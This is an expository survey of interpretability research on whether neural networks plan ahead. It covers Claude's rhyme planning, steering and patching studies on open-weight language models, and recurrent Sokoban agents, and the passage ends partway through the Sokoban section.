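The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features below that layer automatically match the graph. This makes some of these tests less informative than they look, so the researchers rely most on changes in what Claude writes. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

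### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

In the main example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Choosing the most probable token at each step, Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then built an attribution graph for the last word.

An important group of features was active on the line break between the two lines, which the model treats as a token. If Claude had improvised, the important features would have been much later, at "starving", the last position before the rhyme, where features for the sound and for the meaning would have jointly promoted "rabbit". Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et", and those activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the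 candidate features promoted features for saying "rabbit". The full graph also included features for parts of the sound, such as the "ab" in "grab".

The line break is a convenient place to store information that later tokens will need, even though the token itself has nothing to do with hunger or rabbits. The tree-searching network that Brinkmann and colleagues studied used commas in a similar way. Lindsey and colleagues saw the same thing in other prompts. When a user asked for harmful information, for example, features for a harmful request were often active on the line breaks after the user's message.

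In this couplet, at least, Claude seems to form its plan once and then use it as it writes, whereas the tree network starts again at every token. Claude's candidate features were active only at the line break, so any later word that depends on them has to get the information from there through attention.

### Tests of the final word

In the first interventions, the researchers kept the words of the second line fixed and measured the probability of different final words. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhyme sounds. These changes strongly affected which word Claude would put at the end.

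They then repeated one intervention at each position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" with a feature they had found in a different poem. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

The suppression half of that test is not very informative, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were not active anywhere else. The injection half is better evidence. If injecting "green" only made the word a more likely output, it should have worked at other positions too, perhaps best at those closest to the end of the line. It failed at those positions, which suggests that Claude uses rhyme information specifically from the line break.

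### Tests of the words in between

These results show only forward planning, so Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like", to test whether the planned word also shapes the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features at the line break appeared in this graph too, where they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

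This is the kind of evidence that Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires, because the word "like" comes three words before the rhyme and it changed to suit a different ending.

The researchers also let Claude rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, sampling 500 times per experiment to estimate how often the line ended in each word. Claude restructured the line to lead to the word the intervention favoured. With "rabbit" suppressed, for example, it could write a line that ended naturally in "habit".

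In the broadest test, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" as planned words in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and Claude had originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", both of which lead naturally to the injected word.

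However, neither of them rhymes with "light". The injected word overrode the need to rhyme, and Claude did not go back to a word that fitted. This suggests that finding a rhyme and writing a line towards it are at least partly separate processes, and that the second will work with whatever word it is given.

The 70% figure measures how often Claude ended a line with the injected word, which is easier than writing a line that prepares for it. Of the four "green" lines the paper prints, three end in "and green", a phrase that can be attached to almost any list of adjectives. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the result was "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" fits the grammar but not the meaning.

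One of the "rabbit" lines among the paper's selected successes ends in "hare". Either the researchers counted near misses, or that poem was a success only for "green". The line also suggests that the injected feature represents the animal as well as the word "rabbit". A plan for a rhyme has to specify the sound, since "hare" would not have rhymed with "grab it".

### How far the evidence goes

The injections show only that Claude can write towards a word that someone else has placed at the line break. The suppression tests are more relevant to whether Claude normally puts a word there, because they act on features that it activated by itself.

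Even suppression can do more than remove a plan. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value. If they did the same with "rabbit", they would have pushed Claude away from the word as well as removing the representation of it. That could make "rabbit" less likely even if Claude had not been relying on the plan. It explains the change to "like" less convincingly, because that change was towards a specific alternative.

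A very strong intervention may also reveal little about how a model usually works, because it can create activations that the model would never produce by itself. In a different experiment, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their level in an ordinary prompt to make Claude give synonyms instead of antonyms, a strength they describe as unnatural.

How often Claude plans its rhymes is also unclear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They say the transcoder, a network trained to imitate Claude, may have missed the relevant features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. If Claude doesn't always plan, their original hypothesis of improvisation could still be correct for many poems. The missing features alone can't show which explanation is right.

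The paper's examples are also selected successes. The researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present the case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that those mechanisms are typical. The most detailed evidence about rhyme comes from a single couplet.

Attention is the largest gap in the explanation. The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that information from the line break reaches "starving", but not why "starving" attends to the line break. It also can't fully explain how Claude determines that the rhyme is due now and not two words later. Claude needs some way to track its progress through the line, or it might write "rabbit" too early.

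This is a known weakness of the method. When the researchers studied how Claude finds the opposite of "small", they concluded that one crucial step seemed to work by changing where attention heads attend, which their graph could not show. They call this case a kind of counterexample to their approach.

The simplified diagrams leave out other parts of the computation too. For example, one feature in Claude's late layers is active just before "rabbit" but makes that word less likely, while making the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers suspect such features regulate the model's confidence, but are not sure. The finding that the word at the line break matters still holds, but the path from sound to candidate to finished line is only a partial account of how Claude wrote the couplet.

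Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameters, so outside researchers have had to look for the same behaviour in other models.

### Do two candidates amount to search?

Lindsey and colleagues see the presence of both "rabbit" and "habit" as a sign of planning. They think Claude is considering several alternatives, and that pushing it towards either word changes what it does. The experiments support the claim about the effect of pushing, but "considering" is harder to justify if it means more than having both words active at once.

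Search involves examining where the alternatives lead, as Saparov and colleagues' networks appear to do with the branches of a graph. Nothing in the rhyme study shows that Claude works out one line ending in "habit" and another ending in "rabbit", then chooses the better one. The sound of "grab it" could bring up both words by association, and the carrot in the first line would then favour "rabbit", so Claude could choose between the words without considering what line either would need.

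So the couplet is good evidence of planning, but not of search. It also doesn't meet Bush and colleagues' stricter standard for planning, which includes evaluating the plans. To show search, researchers would have to find something like a representation of the phrase needed to reach "habit", and show that changing this phrase affects which rhyme Claude chooses. Writing a couplet may be too easy a task to produce such evidence, because a fluent writer can fit a line to almost any common word. A better test would use rhymes that look suitable at the line break but turn out to be unreachable, perhaps because of a strict metre.

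The paper also describes Claude's preparation for "rabbit" as "backward chaining". That term usually means stepping back from the goal one link at a time, as in the climb through a tree. In the couplet, the planned word makes Claude more likely to write a comparison, but the study does not trace a chain of steps from the end of the line to its beginning. Another of the paper's cases is a little closer to the usual meaning, because Claude starts with a target answer to a calculation and makes up an intermediate value that would lead to it.

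### Planned words in newer Claude models

Anthropic researchers returned to rhyme in 2026 with a different method. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, requires no transcoder. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model goes on to say, averaged over many contexts:

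$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 text samples. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

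The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then swapped each activation's component along the lens's direction for "fight" with its component along the direction for "light", and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The line now ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

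This supports the earlier finding with a newer model and a method that doesn't depend on a transcoder. However, the test is weaker in one respect, because Gurnee and colleagues made the exchange at every position, whereas Lindsey and colleagues intervened only at the line break. The choice of "coming" could therefore have depended on a representation of "fight" that was active at the word just before "coming". That would still be planning, since "fight" was two words away, but it wouldn't show that the model used a plan made at the line break.

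The 2026 paper also tested the lens on a set of poetry prompts, where it found planned rhymes at the line break more reliably than two older tools. One of these, the tuned lens, found almost none. It is trained to predict the model's next token, and the token after a line break gives little information about how the line will end. The researchers built the test from cases where they already knew what the model should be representing, so the results measure how well the lens works, not how often Sonnet 4.5 plans.

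In a cruder experiment, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer simple questions, but it became much worse at writing sonnets than an unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The loss of planned rhymes may be part of the reason, but the intervention also removes many other concepts that a poem needs, so it can't isolate their contribution.

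The carrot couplet appears again in the same paper, this time written by Claude Opus 4.6. A language model acting as an automated investigator judged four claims about how Opus 4.6 planned the rhyme. It did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a tool that requires more compute and describes activations in sentences. But its judgments were graded against the findings of an earlier study that used the second tool, so the agreement does not independently confirm the claims.

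The couplet had also been public since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. If so, "rabbit" could be present at the line break because the model memorized the couplet. New couplets, like the one about the soldier, are better evidence that a model has chosen its own rhyme.

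## Rhyme planning tested in open-weight language models

Experiments on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have partly reproduced the rhyme-planning result from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In most models that rhyme well, an intervention at the end of the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second. The evidence that the earlier words in the second line lead up to that rhyme is weaker. Only a few models use rhyme information at the line break, where representations of Haiku's planned words appeared.

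### Changing the rhyme in advance

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, ran the broadest test, on 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They did not need a transcoder. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ing". To switch a model from one rhyme to another, they steered it with the difference between its average activations for the two sounds, measured at one token near the end of 85 lines each:

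$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}}-\bar{x}_{\text{old}})$

They applied this vector at that one token, in one layer, and let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the token and layer that worked best. They generated 50 completions for each of the 20 remaining lines per sound. According to Maar's project page on Manifund, a research-funding site, the computing cost $600 to $800.

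With steering, models ended the second line in the new rhyme about as often as they ended it in the correct rhyme without steering. The steered rate was much lower only for the models worst at rhyming, such as the smallest Gemma 3 model before instruction tuning (further training to follow requests).

Steering towards a particular word was harder. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they could shift the probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The two words rhyme, so a model that stores only the sound would have no information about which one to write. In Haiku, by contrast, injecting the feature for a specific word usually made the line end in that word.

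Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models on 985 opening lines of couplets, which a larger Qwen3 model had written on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for its rhyme sound and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8-billion and 14-billion models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page". Their rule for finding rhyme features missed some, which may have lowered the success rate.

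### Looking back from the end of the line

These interventions would also work on a model that only began computing the rhyme just before producing it. Hanna and Ameisen found a circuit in the larger Qwen3 models that works in roughly this way. They built feature circuits, similar to the attribution graphs made for Haiku, for up to 100 successful couplets per model. One couplet began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14-billion-parameter model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

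The model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through it, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark that a line ended. Attention then brings the features for the rhyme sound into the second line, one for the vowel in "stayed" and another for the final "d". These features eventually promote "laid". After the rhyme, the end-of-line features become active again and the model ends the line.

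This explains how a model could tell that the rhyme is due and why it attends to the first line at that point, both of which the Haiku study left open. The interventions support the explanation. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the near-end features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too soon, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features, the larger models rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously completed correctly, though the text stayed fluent. Redirecting the attention of the five most affected heads reduced rhyming less, so these heads are probably not the whole mechanism.

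A similar lookup seems to operate in Gemma 2 9B. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but influence the choice of words only at certain points, usually late in the line. In four examples, inserting these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next token.

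Looking back in this way isn't latent planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition. Suppose a model writes "Hope flickers where the shadows" without regard to the rhyme, and only then looks up the sound of "stayed" and chooses "laid". Changing the stored sound would change the last word but not the five words before it, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

### Rhyme information at the line break

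The position of an intervention affects how much it can show. Altering the early-layer activations at the last word of the first line is almost the same as replacing that word in the prompt, so any model that rhymes should respond to it. The line break has no rhyme sound of its own, so if altering the activations there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved rhyme information to that position.

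All 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested responded to steering at the last word, typically in lower layers. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break, though slightly less than at the last word.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether rhyme information is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from activations at various positions, and tested them on 200 more. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first token of the second line. The gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 between the 1-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. The gap was not distinguishable from zero in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

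They then patched activations between prompts whose first lines ended in words of similar meaning but different sound, such as "fright" and "fear". The prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line. After a patch from the "fear" prompt, a model that had read "fright" could write "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched, in per cent, when they patched every layer at one position:

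| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, probes could decode the rhyme from activations at the line break, but changing those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme the models produced. Both models take the rhyme from the last word before the break.

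Patching Gemma 3 27B one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme in early layers. Its influence fell sharply around layer 30 of 62, as the line break's influence rose. Patching the line break had the largest effect at layer 33, where it switched the rhyme in 63% of completions. Ma and Rui traced the transfer of rhyme information to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they let the changed rhyme reach the line break only through these heads, the final rhyme switched in 57% of completions, or 90% of the peak effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

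The patching results rest on only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each. At layer 33 the success rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average is 48% to 78%. The list of five heads could also change with other rhymes. The difference between models is better supported, because Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds. Steering at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in the middle layers of Gemma 3 27B, but its success rate stayed at noise level in the other two large models.

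Even Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break. The same was true when they blocked only the last word, but blocking both positions seriously hurt its performance. This is compatible with the patching result, because a patch supplies a conflicting rhyme, while blocking one position leaves the correct rhyme available at the other.

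The five heads might simply copy the rhyme sound to the line break for later lookup, without the model using it to plan the line. Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme and did not test whether the model chose the earlier words to fit it.

In smaller models, the line break seems to play no part in planning the rhyme. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a single-author preprint, looked for Haiku's result in four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word's features at the line break strongly affected the start of the new line instead of its end. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", in a poem that called for a rhyme with "about".

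Since those features might have been the wrong ones, Jacopin also replaced the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. The result is consistent with the model taking the rhyme directly from the earlier word, which the replacement did not change.

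### What earlier decoding studies measured

Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B contain information that they don't use, which is a reason for caution about earlier work that relied on decoding. Pal and colleagues (2023) used probes and related tools in *Future Lens* to read upcoming tokens from a model's activations, but Hanna and Ameisen point out that the paper did not call this planning. Dong and colleagues did call it planning, though Hanna and Ameisen's retest found little sign that the decoded information controlled the choice of story animal.

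The stories also required little planning from the models. One introduces its animal as "a small, curious fox". Many animals can be small and curious, so a model could write those words without planning for a fox.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked a different question in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Hanna and Ameisen describe this line of work as a search for representations that do not help to predict the next token. Such a representation would be useful only later, so it would show that a model computes something in advance, but not that it plans backward.

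How far ahead a probe can predict also depends on the text. On ordinary prose, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. Probes did much better on couplets, where the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. The prose results show no sign of general foresight at that distance, whereas the first line of a couplet already limits which words can end the second.

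### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues test whether a model prepares for a rhyme earlier in the line by removing the first line of a couplet. For example, if a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick", they give it only "And stood for years, enduring every" and let it choose the last word again. Any preference for "-ick" must then come from the second line's own words.

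All 23 models restored the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other nine sounds appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at a similar rate. In the "brick" example, steering towards "-ain" changed the ending from "every trick" to "sun and rain". "Sun" makes "rain" a natural choice even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

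Hanna and Ameisen found no evidence that Qwen3 models choose the earlier words of a line to fit a planned rhyme. They had each model write a second line, then steered it towards a new rhyme and had it write the line again. They removed the last word from both versions and had the model complete each one, again steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the steered version had been chosen to fit the new rhyme, the model should have completed that version with the rhyme more often than the original. It did so equally often for both. In the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, steering changed the earlier words more than random sampling did, but the changed words were no better suited to the new rhyme.

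The results disagree partly because the tests control for different things. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the steering itself pushes the model toward a particular rhyme, so a small contribution from the earlier words would be hard to see. Maar and colleagues remove that help, which makes their test more sensitive. But their steering vector captures any average difference between two sets of lines, which for "-ight" may include some of the meaning shared by words like "light", "night" and "bright", as well as the sound. A line about light would then lead to the right rhyme partly because of its subject.

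The regeneration test also can't show how early the model selected the rhyme. A model could pass the test by selecting "rain" only when three words remained, then writing "sun and" to lead up to it. That would be planning, because "rain" shaped the two words before it, but it would not be a plan for the whole line.

Hanna and Ameisen found hints of the same short-range preparation. In a small minority of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, a feature for the specific rhyme word was active before the word appeared, for instance before the phrase "in the night". They also used such features to steer the model as it continued fragments of children's stories. Some continuations prepared for the feature's word, as in "had a recurring dream", but at best about 10% contained the word, made sense and prepared for it.

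### Planning one word ahead

The clearest evidence of backward planning in Qwen3 involves planning only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether each model continued with "a" or "an", which depends on the word that follows. The two smallest models always chose "a", which was correct for most of the descriptions. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

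The smaller models often produced the intended noun when given the correct article, so lack of vocabulary doesn't explain the failures. In a similar task about counting animals, small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

In the successful cases, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

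Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, simply because the directions for the two words happen to be similar. They held all the model's other features fixed, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. Most of the effect disappeared, so the planned noun must work largely through intermediate features, including ones that promote saying "a" or "an".

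Maar and colleagues found that steering affected the choice of article in every model they tested, down to 1 billion parameters. When they steered at the end of a question from an answer such as "an eye" towards "a heart", the share of "a" and "an" shifted accordingly. This is compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's results, because steering can shift how often a model says "an" even in models much smaller than those that reliably choose the article by themselves. Boosting the "accountant" features already worked at 4 billion parameters.

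The steering vector may also carry both the article and the noun, since it comes from questions whose answers begin with different articles. A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B partly addresses this objection. The model had to complete "Now there" with "are 3". For one question, steering towards an answer of 1 produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When "is" was added to the prompt instead of steering, the model never went on to say "1", so the vector had changed the answer as well as the verb. Steering worked unusually well on that question, however. Across the test questions, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time.

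### Planning and improvisation in the same model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a test for telling planning from improvisation one prediction at a time. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a specific word that appears later, and if suppressing it removes that word and changes both the next word and at least one word in between. If a feature matters only immediately before its word appears, the model is improvising. The researchers excluded cases in which the later word was already in the prompt or suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

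They gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the criteria at any word before "habit". Features for sounds and for compulsion (the first line says "had to grab it") combined to promote "habit" only at the end of the line. This finding agrees with Jacopin's later results for the same model.

The model did sometimes plan when it wrote computer code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. One was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before the model wrote `digits`, a feature promoting "sort" was already active, and the model then wrote code to sort the digits. Suppressing the feature made the model start with `max` instead, and the program failed. In other cases the model improvised, sometimes switching between planning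 and improvising from one token to the next.

Some of the coding examples are less convincing than others. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest supposed planning feature is on the word "find" in the prompt, and promotes a "2" in the final formula. If "find" comes before "tetrahedral" in the prompt, the model has not yet read which kind of number to compute, so suppressing a feature there could spoil the answer for a reason unrelated to planning.

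Nainani and colleagues also compared the model with its base version, which had no instruction tuning. On tasks the tuned model solved, the base version did as well when the solution involved improvisation but worse when it involved planning. The base version still planned in some cases, so they concluded that instruction tuning had refined the ability to plan rather than creating it.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

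A model might read a line ending in "bright", keep the sound "-ight", and choose "night" only when it reaches the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues would count this as successful forward planning, because changing the sound changes the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen would also call it forward planning, but not latent planning unless the model also chose the earlier words to prepare for the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues would call it improvising, because the model represents no specific word in advance. Ma and Rui would find that the model relies on the last word of the first line and has not formed a planning site at the line break.

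All four descriptions could be correct. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", but their evidence is strongest for the claim that every model carries the rhyme forward and can be steered to a different one. It is weaker for the claim that every model chooses an ending and writes the whole line towards it, as Haiku sometimes appears to do.

### What changes with scale

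Larger models rhyme better, and their activations at line breaks contain more readable information about the rhyme. Within Qwen3, larger models are also better at choosing an article to suit a noun they haven't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn how that word constrains the ones before it, and these constraints differ from task to task. Their Spanish test fits this view, since even the larger models often failed to choose "la" before a feminine noun and had few features for the planned word.

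Some of the apparent growth in planning may be better rhyming. In Maar and colleagues' data, all the planning measures rise with rhyming ability. When the researchers kept only cases in which a model rhymed reliably, the measures agreed less closely with one another. One measure, how early in the line steering first changed the model's preferred word, also depended much less on model size than the others did.

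Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, but the larger Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B do not, so size alone does not explain the difference. Tokenization is one possible reason, because Qwen and Llama treat a comma and the line break after it as a single token, while Gemma separates them. But the opening lines that Maar and colleagues print have no final comma, and the same two Gemma models still stood out.

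Instruction tuning probably matters too, but its effect varies by task. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on planning than their base versions. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". The 14-billion-parameter threshold for "an" is therefore a result about one task in one family of models. Planning for a rhyme across a whole line was still rare at that size.

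## Recurrent agents that learn to plan in Sokoban

Outside language models, some of the most detailed evidence of planning inside a neural network comes from recurrent agents that learned from rewards alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which many bad moves cannot be undone.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, but boxes can't be pulled. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved. Other mistakes only become apparent later. For example, pushing the first box onto the nearest target earns a reward but can block the only corridor to the other targets. To avoid this, the player has to work out later pushes before making the early ones. The levels in these studies are computer-generated 10×10 grids with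 a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agents train on up to 900,000 levels and are tested on new ones, so memorised solutions don't help.

### A planner made of general-purpose parts

Earlier agents for such puzzles usually had some planning built in. Some searched with a model of the game, and others had networks whose structure imitated a planning algorithm. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model-free agent, which has neither a model of the game nor a search procedure, could do as well with ordinary components. They called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

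A ConvLSTM is a memory layer laid out like the board. It keeps a vector for every square and updates each one with a small filter, called a kernel, that covers the square and its immediate neighbours. The same kernel applies everywhere on the board. The best-studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before each move:

$s_t=f(f(f(s_{t-1},i_t),i_t),i_t)$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board at move $t$, $s_t$ is the whole memory after that move, and $f$ is one tick (one pass through the stack). The agent therefore has nine layers of computation per move, and its memory carries over to the next move. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so information can cross the grid faster than one square at a time. A small final network then outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward.

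The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Nobody shows it solutions or tells it the rules.

Guez and colleagues compared the percentage of unseen levels that different networks could solve:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80 | 99 |
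| ResNet (deep convolutional network, no memory) | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A (simulates future moves) | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM(3,3) (same repetition, memory not laid out as a grid) | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC (network shaped like a search tree) | 1 | 57 |
| VIN (network shaped like a route-planning algorithm) | 12 | 56 |

The DRC beat all three networks with planning built into their structure. Recurrence alone was not enough, since the LSTM with a flat memory did much worse than the ResNet, which has no memory.

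Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's behaviour, without looking inside it. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. When the agent trained on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller DRC with one layer and one tick. The larger agent also coped with seven boxes instead of four, with a 3.5% drop in performance.

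One experiment tested whether extra computation time helped by making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same picture repeatedly. This raised the solve rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed ten times. The flat LSTM did not improve. A planner would benefit from the extra time, but so might a network that uses rules of thumb and needs several ticks to spread information across the board.

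### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and probed it for two facts about each square: whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would push a box off it. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode had ended.

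Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square, yet it did far better than probes that read the board itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares to a probe's input hardly helped, which suggests that the agent stores information about each square's future at that square. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and they often showed a complete solution within the first few moves of an episode. The box routes had far fewer mistakes than the agent's own walking routes, and most mistakes disappeared later in the episode.

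The arrows also show how a plan develops. In one small level, a box near the bottom right has to reach a target at the top right. One chain of arrows extends from the box towards the target, a little further with each move. Another extends from the target back towards the box. The two chains meet and form a single route. In other levels, routes for two boxes grow during the same tick.

Bush and colleagues therefore compare the process to a parallel bidirectional search. A bidirectional search works from the start and the goal at once, so each half covers only part of the distance. The DRC can extend all its routes together because it applies its kernels to every square at once, whereas a conventional program extends one position at a time. The network in the earlier section that finds paths in trees also steps back from the goal, but it doesn't search forward from the start.

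Some routes appear and then disappear. In another small level, the first plan takes a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. That route is short, but the box would block the corridor and keep the agent from reaching the side it needs to push from. Within a few ticks, the arrows through the corridor vanish and a longer route replaces them. In other levels, the arrows from two boxes first lead to the same target, then the arrows from one box change to lead elsewhere.

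In a more systematic test, the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behavior improved over those ticks.

### Making the agent follow another plan

To test whether these representations control the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the direction for one move to a single square at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent to walk in 200 levels and paths for it to push a box along in another 200. The baseline edits used random directions of similar strength.

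| Edited layer | Walking: probe direction | Walking: random | Pushing: probe direction | Pushing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rate of the random edits varied greatly between sets of directions, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it. The real edits worked much more often. They specified only the start of the long route, so the agent had to supply the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues print, the probes then decode a new plan that follows the long route.

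They also tested whether the agent's plans and its benefit from extra thinking time developed together. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many extra medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it had to wait five steps before moving. The two measures were strongly correlated, and waiting did not reliably help the agent until probes could read its plans fairly well. Many other abilities improve over the same period, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits.

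### Walking in circles to gain time

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, studied a separately trained DRC(3,3). In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they used similar probes on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements correctly predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps ahead.

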